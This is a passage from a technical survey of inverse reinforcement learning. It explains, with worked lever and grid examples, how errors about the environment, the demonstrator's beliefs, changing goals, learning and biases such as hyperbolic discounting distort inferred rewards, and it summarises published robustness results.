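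Limiting the size of the rewards makes the mistake less serious but does not prevent it. Dividing the stronger Reward 2 by 100 gives a penalty of 0.89 and a reward of 0.1 per step. Lever a is then worth 0.01 if it never slips and −0.008 if it slips 2 per cent of the time, so the preference still reverses. The STARC distance is still 1 because it ignores scale. But if every reward lies between −1 and 1, slipping can change the difference in value between the levers by at most 0.36, while the difference itself can be anything from −20 to 20. An observer who sees a strong preference can therefore trust its direction.

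Restricting what the reward depends on can help more. If the observer knows that the demonstrator cares only about the rooms, the gap between the levers is 9(x − y) with perfect levers, 8.82(x − y) with the slipping one and about 8.1(x − y) with the lower discount factor. All three gaps have the same sign, so neither mistake can reverse the preference. This works because the building is so simple. If the route to room X went through a very unpleasant corridor, a reward that depends only on states could again combine a large penalty with a large benefit.

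The restriction also has to be true. If the person has the stronger Reward 2 and the slipping lever, the restriction gives x − y = −0.8/9, or about −0.09. The observer would report that this person mildly prefers room Y, when they actually value room X at 10 more per step.

Skalse and Abate suggest a probabilistic version of the same idea. If the true reward is, say, 95 per cent likely to belong to a set without troublesome pairs, and the algorithm always picks a reward from that set when one fits, the inference is sound with at least that probability. Simple rewards might form such a set, but someone would have to show both that they do and that people's rewards are simple. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan obtained a more encouraging result in 2022, under stronger assumptions.

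### What the demonstrator believes

So far the observer has been mistaken about the environment, but often the demonstrator is. Suppose that lever a slips 2 per cent of the time and the demonstrator with the stronger Reward 2 doesn't know this. They pull it 73 per cent of the time. An observer who knows about the slipping will conclude that the demonstrator prefers lever a even though it slips, when the demonstrator would switch to b if they knew. An observer with the same false belief as the demonstrator would have interpreted the choice correctly.

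The observer needs the demonstrator's description of the environment to work out what they want, and the true description to help them get it. Using a more accurate description can make the inference worse if the demonstrator doesn't share it.

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) try to infer what the demonstrator believes about how actions change the environment. Their method starts with tasks whose rewards the observer knows, and assumes that the demonstrator follows the maximum causal entropy model given those beliefs. It then searches for the beliefs that make the observed actions most likely. One task is rarely enough, because if someone always steers for the same flag, their actions fit the belief that every button leads straight to it. That belief no longer explains their actions when they steer for many flags in different places.

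Researchers tested whether estimating a user's beliefs about the environment helps IRL learn rewards. They used a seven-by-seven grid and a simulated user who had the four direction buttons mixed up (pressing "left" might move them down). Standard IRL, which assumed that the user knew what the buttons did, failed to learn the right reward. The same algorithm learned an accurate reward when the researchers first estimated the user's beliefs from other tasks and gave it those beliefs. A method that tried to learn the reward and the dynamics together did better than chance but much worse than this two-step approach.

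The researchers also had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player uses three engines to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each person played 45 rounds without help and 45 with it, in an order that varied between participants. The estimated beliefs corresponded to a slower version of the game, which fits the researchers' impression that people underestimated gravity. In the assisted rounds, the computer worked out where the player expected each action to take the craft, then chose the action that would actually take it there.

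With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. Reddy and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that they had estimated the players' beliefs accurately. But the assistance also cut the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, which weakens that evidence because a slower craft may be easier to land whatever the pilot believes. The researchers also didn't try to infer what the players wanted, since they already knew.

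The tennis study by Anderson and colleagues also relies on a known reward. As Rawat and Rust describe it, the state is the score within a game and the action is the direction of the serve, so the remaining unknown is how the server thinks each direction affects the chance of winning. The same inference works in the lever building. If the observer knows that someone has the stronger Reward 2 and sees them pull lever a 31 per cent of the time, the equation −89 + 90(1 − p) = −0.8 gives p = 0.02 as the person's estimate of the chance of slipping.

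Even when the reward is known, as in tennis, inferring the demonstrator's beliefs about the environment requires a further assumption about their form, because the beliefs usually contain far more independent numbers than the observed policy does. With ten states and three actions, a policy provides 20 independent numbers. A full set of beliefs contains 270, since each of the 30 combinations of state and action needs nine independent probabilities.

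### Methods without a map

Some newer IRL methods never estimate the dynamics and instead work directly from records of a state, an action and the state that followed. Rawat and Rust point out that such a method still assumes rational expectations, meaning that the demonstrator's beliefs about the dynamics are correct.

To see why, recall that an action's reward is its total value minus the discounted value of what comes next:

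r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)]

A method without a map estimates the last term from what happened after the action. If 20 out of 1,000 pulls of lever a led to room Y, the method gives Y a weight of 2 per cent. But the demonstrator chose based on what they expected to happen, and a demonstrator who didn't know about the slipping would have given Y no weight.

Rawat and Rust describe a study of serialised fiction by Lee and colleagues, in which readers decide whether to go on to the next chapter. Nobody knows how to write down what a reader expects from an unread chapter, so a method that doesn't require this is attractive. But suppose readers pay for a chapter because they expect the lovers to meet, and it is actually a flashback to somebody's childhood. The data then record payments for a flashback, even though the readers were paying for the meeting. With enough experience of an author, readers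 may learn to expect what the chapters actually contain, but the method assumes that they already have.

### Options the person didn't have

The observer can also be wrong about which actions were possible. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper buying peanuts. The shop has an expensive packet in bright colours and a cheaper, duller one with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the bright one and buys it. A robot that thinks the shopper considered both packets will infer that the shopper likes bright packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

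The robot in the model assumes that a person makes a Boltzmann-rational choice from a set of options, meaning that the person is more likely to choose options with higher reward. Suppose a shopper buys a bright packet. If the set contains only that packet, the probability of buying it is 1 whatever the shopper's tastes, so the purchase provides no information about them. If the set also contains a dull packet, the same purchase is evidence of what the shopper prefers.

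Freedman and colleagues simulated many errors of this kind. In four 20-by-20 grids containing lava, a simulated person chose the best route from a random set, and a robot inferred the reward while assuming a different random set. They measured how much worse this robot did than one that knew the right set. For most errors the loss was small, and the median loss was zero for every type of error. When the person's set included the best possible route and the robot's only mistake was to assume too many or too few routes, some errors improved the robot's behaviour, and the gains and losses cancelled out on average.

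The worst case is when the robot's set of possible routes includes a better one that was closed to the person and omits some worse ones that were open. The route they chose can then be the worst in the robot's set. In one example, the person has two terrible routes and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot compares this route only with shorter ones that have less lava, so it infers that the person likes long walks and lava, when they dislike both. This type of error caused an average loss of 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the robot wrongly included the best route but omitted nothing. A few very large losses, the largest 24.7, account for much of the higher average.

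Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err on the side of assuming too many options, since a robot that includes all the bad ones cannot mistake the person's choice for the worst available. This sensibly guards against that extreme error, but it would not have helped with the peanuts, where the robot wrongly included an option the shopper never saw. In another of their tests, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal. The robot also considered one that avoided the lava but never reached the goal, and this one extra route led it to infer a very wrong reward.

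### Planning for a mismatch

If the observer can't remove the error, an algorithm may be able to allow for it. In *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020) consider a machine that has an accurate model of its own environment but not of the demonstrator's, like a self-driving car that learns from someone driving a different kind of car. The machine is given how much time the demonstrator spends in each state and is trained to match it.

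They first proved a limit on the harm. Let d be the largest difference between the two environments for any one action, adding up the differences in the probabilities of all the next states. Compared with learning from a demonstrator in the machine's own environment, the machine loses at most

γ × R / (1 − γ)² × d

where R is the largest reward in absolute value. A lever that slips 2 per cent of the time gives d = 0.04, because one room's probability falls by 0.02 and the other's rises by 0.02. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 3.6, when policies can differ in value by up to 20. With γ = 0.99 the formula gives 396, which is no use, because the largest possible difference is 200.

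Viano and colleagues' limit shrinks in proportion to the error in the assumed environment. It applies to the performance of a machine that copies the demonstrator, with rewards of bounded size, and not to how accurately the machine infers the demonstrator's reward. It is therefore consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorems, which rule out any such limit for the inferred reward.

But even copying goes wrong in an avoidable way. One of their examples is nearly the same as the lever building, with a reward of 1 per step in room X and −1 in room Y. The demonstrator always pulls lever a but ends up in Y 2 per cent of the time because the lever slips. The machine's levers never slip, so to match the time the demonstrator spends in each room, it has to pull lever b on purpose 2 per cent of the time. As a result, it earns 0.36 less reward.

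The robust algorithm trains the machine against an imaginary opponent that sometimes takes over and makes the worst possible move. If the opponent takes over 2 per cent of the time, it accounts for all the visits to room Y, and the machine learns to always pull lever a. The researchers then remove the opponent, and the loss disappears.

Viano and colleagues tested the robust algorithm against the standard one in five grid environments. The demonstrator's moves went to a random square up to 20 per cent of the time, and the machine's up to 10 per cent. As the difference between the demonstrator's and the machine's environments grew, the standard algorithm did worse, while the robust one stayed close to the performance of a machine that knew the true reward. The robust algorithm did slightly worse than the standard one in some cases where the demonstrator's environment had little noise, because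 it guarded against slips that rarely happened.

The main difficulty is deciding how often the opponent should take over. If the setting is too low, performance falls steadily as the mismatch grows, as it does for the standard algorithm, and if it is too high, the machine becomes too cautious. The main results use the best of four settings, which no one could have identified without access to the true reward. Viano and colleagues recommend basing the choice on a rough estimate of the demonstrator's environment, so the user still has to know roughly how much that environment differs from the assumed one.

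## What happens when the environment, the demonstrator or the goal changes over time?

Most IRL methods assume that the demonstrator's policy is stationary, so they treat choices from different days as samples of one policy. This is valid only if the probability of each choice in a given state stayed the same throughout.

Suppose lever a is worth 1 more than lever b to the demonstrator for 100 days, and then 1 less for the next 100. At temperature 1, they pull lever a about 73 times in the first period and 27 times in the second. An observer who pools the two periods counts 100 pulls of lever a out of 200 and concludes that the demonstrator is indifferent, even though they preferred one of the levers every day.

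Pooling doesn't generally give the average preference either. If lever a is better by 4 in the first period and worse by 1 in the second, the demonstrator pulls it 98 per cent of the time in the first and 27 per cent in the second, or 63 per cent overall. The observer infers a gap of about 0.5, but the average gap is 1.5. Pooling underweights strong preferences because the probability of a pull can't go above 100 per cent.

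A record like this could mean that the building changed, that the demonstrator learned something, or that their goal changed. The observer needs a different correction in each case.

### When the environment drifts

Suppose lever a wears out. It works perfectly in January, but leads to room Y 10 per cent of the time in February and 20 per cent in March. The demonstrator knows this and makes the choice once a day. With Reward 1 (1 for pulling lever a), the wear makes no difference to the demonstrator. With Reward 2 (−8 for the pull and 1 for each step in room X), lever a is worth −8 + 9(1 − p), where p is the chance that it leads to room Y.

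| Month | Chance of slipping | Pulls of lever a, Reward 1 | Pulls of lever a, Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0% | 73% | 73% |
| February | 10% | 73% | 52% |
| March | 20% | 73% | 31% |

An observer who tracks the wear can now tell the two rewards apart, because each month acts as a separate environment, like the different mazes Villin and colleagues used.

If the observer doesn't know about the wear, the same data are misleading. Over the three months combined, someone with Reward 2 pulls lever a 52 per cent of the time and looks almost indifferent. Month by month, the demonstrator seems to like lever a less and less, so the observer would expect them to keep avoiding it after a repair. In fact, they would go back to pulling it 73 per cent of the time.

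An observer who tracks the changes must also consider whether the demonstrator expected them. This doesn't matter in the lobby, where each pull works or slips on the day. But a family may buy a house on a noisy road because they expect a bypass to divert the traffic in three years. An observer who models only this year's roads would wrongly conclude that the family likes living near traffic.

### When the demonstrator is still learning

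A newcomer to the building doesn't know what the levers do. In *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, Giles and Chan (2020) used simulated demonstrators to study what an observer can infer from such a person. Each simulated learner starts with an estimate of zero for every action's value, chooses by the softmax formula and revises its estimates after each run. The observer knows this rule and uses it to work out, for each candidate reward, how the learner's estimates would have changed and how probable that makes the choices that followed.

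The simplest case has two actions. One usually gives an apple and the other usually gives a banana, but the outcomes swap with some probability. If that probability is 50 per cent, the choice has no effect. An expert knows this and chooses at random, which reveals nothing about which fruit the expert likes. A learner who likes apples and happens to get one from the first action will lean towards that action next time. This is superstition, but the observer can infer from it which fruit the learner likes. Over two runs, the learner revealed the same amount however often the outcomes swapped, whereas the expert revealed less as the actions became less reliable.

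Giles and Chan built a problem with four states, three actions and four candidate rewards. They made three of the rewards by applying potential shaping to the fourth. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator that has finished learning behaves identically under all four, so an observer can only guess which is correct. But after watching 500 runs by a demonstrator that was still learning, with β = 5, the observer was almost certain of the correct reward.

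The lever example shows where the extra information comes from. Adding 5 to the reward for both levers is a case of shaping (with a potential of −5 in the lobby), and a settled demonstrator with Reward 1 still pulls lever a 73 per cent of the time. A demonstrator who is still learning might start with estimates of zero, happen to try lever b first and take the reward it gives as its value. Under the original reward, lever b gives 0 and the learner remains undecided. Under the shaped reward it gives 5, so the learner values it much higher than the untried lever a and chooses it again 99 per cent of the time.

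However, a learner with the original reward who began by expecting −5 from each lever would behave exactly the same way. The observer can tell the two rewards apart only by knowing what the learner expected at the start. Giles and Chan's observer knew this because the researchers had set the initial estimates to zero. With real people, uncertainty about their initial expectations would bring back part of the ambiguity about their rewards.

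A learner can also be more informative than an expert in less contrived problems. Giles and Chan used a slippery five-by-five grid with two rewarded squares, each worth between 0 and 4, giving 25 candidate rewards. The learner could reveal more than the expert when the demonstrators chose fairly randomly (β = 2), but the expert revealed more when they chose more reliably (β = 10). In small random decision problems, a learner's runs were individually less informative than an expert's but revealed more in total. An expert keeps repeating the same good choices, while a learner reacts to many different experiences, including bad ones that an expert would avoid.

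These gains disappear if the observer wrongly assumes that the learner is already an expert. In the grid, even after 181 runs, such an observer gave the true reward a probability barely above the initial 4 per cent. Mistaking an expert for a learner was about as bad. The early runs misled the observer most, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse a task before researchers record them.

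Getting the details of the learning rule wrong did less harm. The learners differed in one setting, from 0 to 1, for how much they relied on the rewards they received later in a run rather than on their current estimates. When the true setting was 0.5, an observer who assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 still gave the true reward a probability of at least 20 per cent. This is encouraging, but every learner tested belonged to one family of rules, and the observer always knew β. Giles and Chan did no experiments with people and leave open whether people learn this way.

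### Inferring the reward from each step of learning

If the observer knows the learning rule exactly, every change in the policy is evidence about the reward that caused it. Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, assume that the agent adjusts the parameters of its policy (the numbers that define it) after each action by

new parameters = old parameters + η γ^t R ∇ log π(a|s)

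where η is the learning rate and the gradient ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction that makes the action more likely. A rewarded action therefore becomes more probable. An observer who knows the parameters before and after the step, the gradient and η can solve for the reward R.

Usually the observer sees only actions, so Sivakumar and colleagues group consecutive episodes into bundles, estimate one policy from each bundle and treat the difference between successive estimates as a learning step. They also assume that η is small and known, and that the observer sees every state and action.

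Their main theorem describes the trade-off in any pooling over time. Let B be the number of episodes in a bundle, T the number of steps in each episode and ε the most that the policy can change from one episode to the next. With high probability, the average squared error in the estimated policy is at most

4γ(B − 1)ε/(1 − γ) + 4 log(N/δ)/(BT) + 2ε²(B − 1)²

where N is the number of candidate policies and δ sets the chance that the bound fails. The middle term is the error from having too little data, and it shrinks as the bundle grows. The other two come from mixing different policies, and they grow. The best bundle size depends on how fast the agent learns.

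The bound is too loose to be useful in the paper's own experiment, which had bundles of 15 episodes and γ = 0.999. With those values, the first term is about 56,000ε. The squared error can't exceed 1, so the bound is informative only if ε, the change in the policy per episode, is less than about 0.00002.

The method worked well on a seven-by-seven grid, which the agent learned to cross over 5,000 episodes. A new agent trained on the inferred reward earned 57.8 on average, about the same as the original agent's 57.5. The observer could recover the rough shape of the reward from the first 750 episodes, long before the agent had finished learning. But the result depended on how the observer modelled the agent's policy. The new agent's average fell to 46.9 when the observer used a neural network with 32 hidden units instead of the original agent's 16.

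A mistake about the learning rule could matter more. The rule above uses the reward from a single step, whereas the usual version, REINFORCE, uses all the reward that follows the action. Someone with Reward 2 gets −8 for pulling lever a, but a total of 1 once the room's reward is included. If they learned from totals and the observer assumed single steps, the observer would infer a reward of 1 for the pull instead of −8.

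*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) assumes that the observer watches one or more agents adjust their parameters, and knows that each adjustment is a small, noisy step in the direction that most increases expected reward. The difference between successive parameters therefore gives a noisy estimate of the slope of expected reward at that point, up to an unknown step size. The algorithm combines many of these estimates, giving more weight to those measured near the point it is currently exploring, to reconstruct how expected reward varies across all parameter settings. The basic version also requires the distribution of the agents' starting parameters, but a variant does not.

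This recovers how good each policy is, but not how much the agent values each state or action. Reward 1 and Reward 2 give every policy the same value in the original building, so even perfect knowledge of the slopes would not distinguish them. The method suits a radar or another machine known to learn by gradient steps, but nobody can read a person's policy parameters, and a person's learning rule is as uncertain as their reward.

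### When the reward itself changes

People's tastes change with age and experience, and sometimes because of the system that is observing them. The observer could allow for this by giving the demonstrator a new reward function at every step, but then almost any behaviour fits. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, start from the formula for matching rewards with a time attached to each term:

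r_t(s,a) = log π_t(a|s) + v_t(s) − γE[v_{t+1}(s′)]

Here the temperature is 1, the task has a fixed number of steps and v is zero at the end. The formula gives rewards that explain any policy that always gives every action a nonzero probability, however the policy changes over time and whatever the observer chooses for the other values of v.

With ten states, three actions and 50 steps, a fixed reward has 30 unknown numbers and must fit 1,000 independent observations. Most changing policies would not fit any fixed reward, so a good fit would be evidence for a fixed reward. A reward that can change at every step has 1,500 unknown numbers, and 500 of them remain free after it fits every observation. No observation could be evidence against such a reward, and it can't be used to predict the next step, because nothing connects the next reward to the earlier ones.

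One way to narrow the set of rewards that fit the behaviour is to assume that the reward changes rarely. Shehab and colleagues developed an algorithm that works backwards from the end of the task, extending each segment for as long as a single fixed reward can explain the behaviour in it. When none can, the algorithm marks a switch and starts a new segment. The researchers proved that this gives the smallest possible number of switches.

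In a test on a five-by-five grid, where the demonstrator's goal switched five times in 50 steps, the algorithm found all five switches when given the exact policy or 8 million simulated runs. It found an average of 3.5 with a million runs and 1.1 with 200,000. It never found too many, because with less data, an explanation with fewer switches can still fit. An observer with a realistic amount of data would therefore tend to miss real changes of goal.

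Another restriction is that the reward always combines the same few features, with only their weights changing. A thirsty animal and a tired one might both care about water and home, but in different proportions. With two features, the example above needs at most 160 numbers (60 for the features and 100 for their weights over time) instead of 1,500. Shehab and colleagues' method infers both the features and the weights.

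The researchers tested the learned rewards in a grid with new barriers, scoring each method by how well it predicted the behaviour of an agent with the true reward (closer to zero is better). The true reward scored −1.250, the learned rewards −1.252 and a copy of the old policy −1.285. A single fixed reward scored worst, at −1.324, even though the researchers had given that method the true features. The ranking was the same in a grid with sticky squares. So when goals change, fitting one fixed reward can transfer worse than copying the old policy without inferring a reward.

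The observer can also assume that the weights drift slowly, so that each day's choices are evidence about the days around it. If the gap between the levers changes by at most 0.01 a day, the observer can pool 20 days of choices and the gaps will differ by no more than 0.2. However, *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) cites evidence that animals jump between distinct strategies. If someone's gap jumped from 1 to −1 overnight, a method with this limit would report a gradual change over 200 days, including a period of indifference in the middle that never happened.

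A demonstrator whose goal changes may go left from a square at one time and right from it at another. This has the same effect as a mistake, and with enough such conflicts, only trivial rewards make all the behaviour optimal. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) divide the record into segments and require the behaviour to be optimal only within each segment, among the states visited there.

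Their example is a simulated snake on a 48-by-48 grid, chasing a reward that moves to a random square whenever the snake reaches it. The record contains 2,022 actions, during which the reward moved 48 times. The method found every reward location and predicted 94 per cent of the snake's actions. But the researchers gave the algorithm the time of each change, so the snake's last position before the change already revealed the reward's location.

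Every method that handles changing rewards also needs an assumption about foresight. In Shehab and colleagues' model, the demonstrator knows how their reward will change and plans for it. Suppose someone would enjoy room X for five steps, with a reward of 1 per step, and then hate it forever, with a reward of −1 per step. From the lobby, the room is worth about −1.6 to them if they foresee the change and 9 if they don't. An observer who sees them avoid lever a and assumes they don't foresee the change will conclude that they already dislike the room.

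### Mice that switch goals

Sheng and colleagues assume the opposite, that at each moment the animal plans as if its present goal will last. They applied their model to recordings of ten mice exploring a dark labyrinth with 127 locations for seven hours. The mice had limited access to water beforehand, and one dead end supplied water at most once every 90 seconds. The researchers divided the recordings into 238 sequences of 500 steps.

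The model has a fixed number of reward functions and a small neural network that estimates which one is active at each step, based on the sequence so far. The algorithm alternates between assigning steps to rewards and refitting each reward to its steps. With three rewards, it found one that leads to the water, one that leads back to the entrance and one with no clear destination, which the researchers call exploration. The data had no labels for these goals. Switches between them tended to coincide with visits to the water or the entrance.

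On sequences held back for testing, the average log-likelihood of the mice's moves rose from −0.87 with one reward to −0.65 with three. The typical probability given to the move the mouse made therefore rose from about 42 per cent to about 52 per cent. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a rival method that found similar goals and scored −0.73.

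The improvement is good evidence against a single fixed reward based on the mouse's location, but weaker evidence that mice have exactly three goals. The score kept rising as the researchers added rewards, reaching −0.52 with six. They chose three because the task has two obvious destinations and three rewards gave most of the improvement. The neural network's input includes each move as well as the mouse's location, so some of the gain may come from matching the goal to a move already in the input.

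In a simulation with known goals, the demonstrator heads for one corner of a grid, but becomes more likely to give up and return to the start each time it meets a barrier. A method with one fixed reward estimated the main goal slightly better than the switching model did, but was worse at estimating the demonstrator's goal after it gave up.

Even the mice's switches may not all be changes in what they want. The port gives no water for 90 seconds after a drink, so a mouse that always wanted water equally would still have a reason to leave and come back later. The model's state records where the mouse is but not when it last drank, so it can represent the empty port only as a loss of interest in water.

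## How far may the demonstrator depart from optimal behaviour?

People make mistakes even when the environment is fixed and correctly described and their goal never changes. The noisy behavioural models allow for random mistakes, but they treat a repeated mistake as a preference.

Suppose lever a is worth 1 more than lever b, but a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator at temperature 1 consistently overrates lever b by 2. The demonstrator pulls lever b 73 per cent of the time, and an observer unaware of this bias concludes that b is worth 1 more than a. More data only makes the observer more confident in this wrong conclusion.

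### Giving in to temptation

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes Alice, who is looking for somewhere to eat. The shortest way to a vegetarian café goes past a doughnut shop, which has another branch slightly closer to where she starts. Alice sets off for the café but goes into the doughnut shop on the way. This is a poor route whatever she wants, because someone who wanted doughnuts would have gone to the nearer branch.

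Hyperbolic discounting can explain Alice's route. It divides a reward d minutes away by 1 + kd, where k sets how impatient the person is. Suppose k = 1. A doughnut gives Alice 10 when she eats it and −9 a minute later, when she regrets it, for a total of 1 before discounting. Lunch at the café gives her 6. The nearer branch is three minutes from the start, the shop on the way is four and the café is six.

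| Where Alice is | Nearer branch | Shop on the way | Café |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10/4 − 9/5 = 0.70 | 10/5 − 9/6 = 0.50 | 6/7 = 0.86 |
| At the door of the shop on the way | – | 10 − 9/2 = 5.5 | 6/3 = 2 |

At the start, Alice prefers the café, but at the door of the shop she prefers the doughnut because the pleasure is immediate. Evans and colleagues call her "Naive" because she doesn't foresee this change. A "Sophisticated" person with the same tastes would foresee it and might take a longer route to avoid the shop.

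An observer who uses the Boltzmann-rational model without discounting misjudges Alice's preferences. At temperature 1, she goes into the shop 97 per cent of the time when she reaches the door. The observer infers that a doughnut is worth 3.5 more to her than lunch at the café, when in total it is worth 5 less. The observer also has to treat her failure to visit the nearer branch as a mistake. Choosing a different discount factor doesn't help, because under exponential discounting her preference between the shop on the way and the café would be the same at the start and at the door.

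Evans and colleagues built an algorithm that compares many possible explanations of a person's behaviour, each combining tastes, beliefs, an amount of noise and a type of discounting. They gave it three episodes in which the same person ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by the longer route. The algorithm put the probability that the person preferred the café at 0.59. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred a preference for doughnuts and attributed the café visit to noise.

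The researchers also showed the three episodes to 50 people, and 27 of them (54 per cent) thought that the person in the episodes preferred the café. Such a small majority is weak evidence for this reading, but it does suggest that many people don't simply count visits when they judge what someone wants. Nobody can check who was right, because the person is fictional.

### What each model tolerates

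In 2023, Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which departures from each standard model are harmless, assuming unlimited data. A departure is harmless only if the inferred reward meets a chosen criterion whatever the true reward is. Their weaker criterion requires the inferred reward to have the same optimal policies as the true one, and their stronger criterion requires it to rank all policies the same way.

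| Assumed model | Departures that leave the optimal policies right | Departures that leave the ranking of policies right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None; the ranking may be wrong even without a departure |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, provided that every action has some chance and the best actions are the likeliest in every state | A wrong temperature only |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition known | A wrong entropy weight only |

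The optimality model is fragile because the observer looks for a reward under which the observed actions, and no others, are optimal. If a demonstrator choosing between two levers sometimes pulls the worse one by mistake, the observer concludes that the levers are equally good. If the levers are equally good but the demonstrator only ever pulls one, the observer concludes that the other is worse.

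The Boltzmann-rational model allows much larger departures from optimal behaviour under the weaker standard. The demonstrator's mistakes can follow any pattern, as long as the best action remains the most common one in every state. If Alice gave in to temptation 45 per cent of the time and otherwise walked on to the café, the observer would still correctly infer that walking on is best, but at 55 per cent the observer would get it wrong.

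By the stronger standard, the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates very little departure from the pattern of errors it assumes. Suppose three levers, a, b and c, are worth 1, 0.9 and 0. The demonstrator pulls lever a 80 per cent of the time, b 5 per cent and c 15 per cent, because c is easier to reach than b. The observer correctly infers that a is best but wrongly infers that c is better than b, which matters if lever a jams. The temperature must also be the same in every state. If the demonstrator is careful in the morning and careless in the evening, the observer will underestimate how much the evening choices matter to them relative to the morning ones.

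A maximum causal entropy demonstrator can fail even the weaker condition, because it favours actions that keep more options open. Suppose the driver can turn left onto one route home or right towards two, and the left-hand route is better than each of the others by 0.3. A maximum causal entropy driver still turns right 60 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes the driver is Boltzmann-rational infers that turning right is better by about 0.4.

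These results largely hold even when the reward is restricted, for example to a weighted sum of known features. Real demonstrators are unlikely to fit any of the three models exactly. Skalse and Abate cite a study by Orsini and colleagues that found detectable differences between human data and data simulated with the standard models.

### Are small errors harmless?

Under the tolerance theorems, an inference is either right or wrong. In practice, it also matters whether a slightly wrong behavioural model leads to an only slightly wrong reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging result and one encouraging result about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

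They measure the error in the behavioural model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each state, this is

KL = Σ_a π*(a|s) log( π*(a|s) / π̃(a|s) )

where π* is how the demonstrator really acts and π̃ is how the observer assumes someone with the same reward would act. It is zero when the two are the same. They measure the error in the reward by the squared distance between the true reward parameters θ* and the inferred ones θ̃.

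In tasks with continuous actions, an observer can get the reward badly wrong even when the demonstrator's policy is arbitrarily close to the assumed one in every state and for every reward. For any record of behaviour, there is such a demonstrator for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half of the largest possible, even though the record consists of that demonstrator's most likely actions.

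In one example, someone picks a number between 0 and 1. The parameter θ is near 0 if they like low numbers and near 1 if they like high ones. The observer sees them pick 1 and infers that θ is near 1. Their θ is actually near 0, but they also like a tiny interval around 1, which makes them a billion times more likely to pick a number there than they otherwise would be. If the interval is 10⁻¹⁵ wide, they still pick from it less than once in a million tries, so their overall behaviour is almost exactly what the observer's model predicts for θ near 0.

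This example needs a bias aimed at exactly the action that the observer happened to record, and a record that would almost never occur. Hong and colleagues accept that it is unlikely in practice. Their encouraging result therefore averages over the records that the demonstrator might produce:

E[ ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ] ≤ (2/c) × E_s[ KL ]

The average on the right is over the states the demonstrator visits. The number c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity, which means that the log-probability of every action, plotted against the reward parameters, curves downwards at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c.

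With unlimited data, the bound follows from scoring each candidate reward by the average log-probability that the assumed model gives to the demonstrator's actions. The inferred reward has the highest score, and because of the curvature, the true reward scores at least (c/2) × distance² lower. A perfect description of the behaviour would score KL higher than the true reward, and no candidate can score higher than a perfect description. The inferred reward therefore scores at most KL higher than the true reward, so (c/2) × distance² is at most KL.

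Suppose the only unknown in the lever building is the gap in value between the levers, which the observer knows is between −3 and 3. For the Boltzmann-rational model at temperature 1, the curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of pulling lever a. Its smallest value, at the ends of the range, gives c = 0.045. If the true gap is 1 but the demonstrator underrates lever a by 0.15, they pull it 70 per cent of the time instead of 73. The KL divergence is then about 0.0023, so the bound limits the error in the inferred gap to 0.32, compared with an actual error of 0.15.

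Besides contrived biases, the assumption rules out every case in which several rewards fit the same behaviour, including the full lever problem, where the levers and rooms have separate rewards. If two different rewards predicted the same behaviour, strong log-concavity would require the reward halfway between them to make every action more likely, which is impossible because the probabilities must add up to 1. Hong and colleagues say that they set this ambiguity aside to study misspecification on its own.

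The assumption can also fail when there is only one unknown number. In a small grid they describe, going up is worth θ or 10 − θ, whichever is larger. If another direction is worth 6, going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so an observer who sees someone go up can't tell whether θ is 2 or 8.

### Two nearly flat rewards

Two years later, Skalse and Abate reached a much more pessimistic conclusion, proving that no continuous behavioural model is robust to small errors in the predicted policy. A model is continuous if a small enough change in the reward changes the predicted policy only slightly, as in the Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy models. However small the errors, the STARC distance between the true and inferred rewards can be arbitrarily close to 1, its maximum.

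Suppose one person gets 0.001 for pulling lever a and another gets −0.001, and neither cares about anything else. At temperature 1, the first pulls lever a 50.025 per cent of the time and the second 49.975 per cent. Their rewards rank policies in opposite orders, so the STARC distance between them is 1. But a bias of 0.05 percentage points would make one person behave exactly like the other. Even without bias, an observer would need about 16 million pulls to tell them apart reliably.

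Skalse and Abate show that requiring rewards to have some minimum size doesn't exclude such cases if size means the magnitude of the numbers. Adding 10 to the reward for both levers makes the numbers large, but each person is still almost indifferent between the levers, and the two still prefer opposite ones.

It would help to assume that the demonstrator prefers one lever by some minimum amount. Someone with a reward gap of at least 1 between the levers pulls the better one at least 73 per cent of the time, so a bias of one percentage point could never reverse the inference. But this assumption rules out people who really are close to indifferent.

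The optimistic and pessimistic theorems are compatible because they use different measures of error in the inferred reward. The rewards 0.001 and −0.001 are only 0.002 apart by Hong and colleagues' measure, so mistaking one for the other is a tiny error, but it is the largest possible error by the STARC measure.

| Premise | Adversarial example (2022) | Average-case bound (2022) | Perturbation theorem (2024) |
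|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between rewards | Difference in parameters | Difference in parameters | STARC, based on how rewards rank policies |
| Only one reward fits best | Assumed | Assumed | Not assumed |
| Error in the behavioural model | Small in every state and for every reward | Averaged over visited states, for the true reward | Small for every reward |
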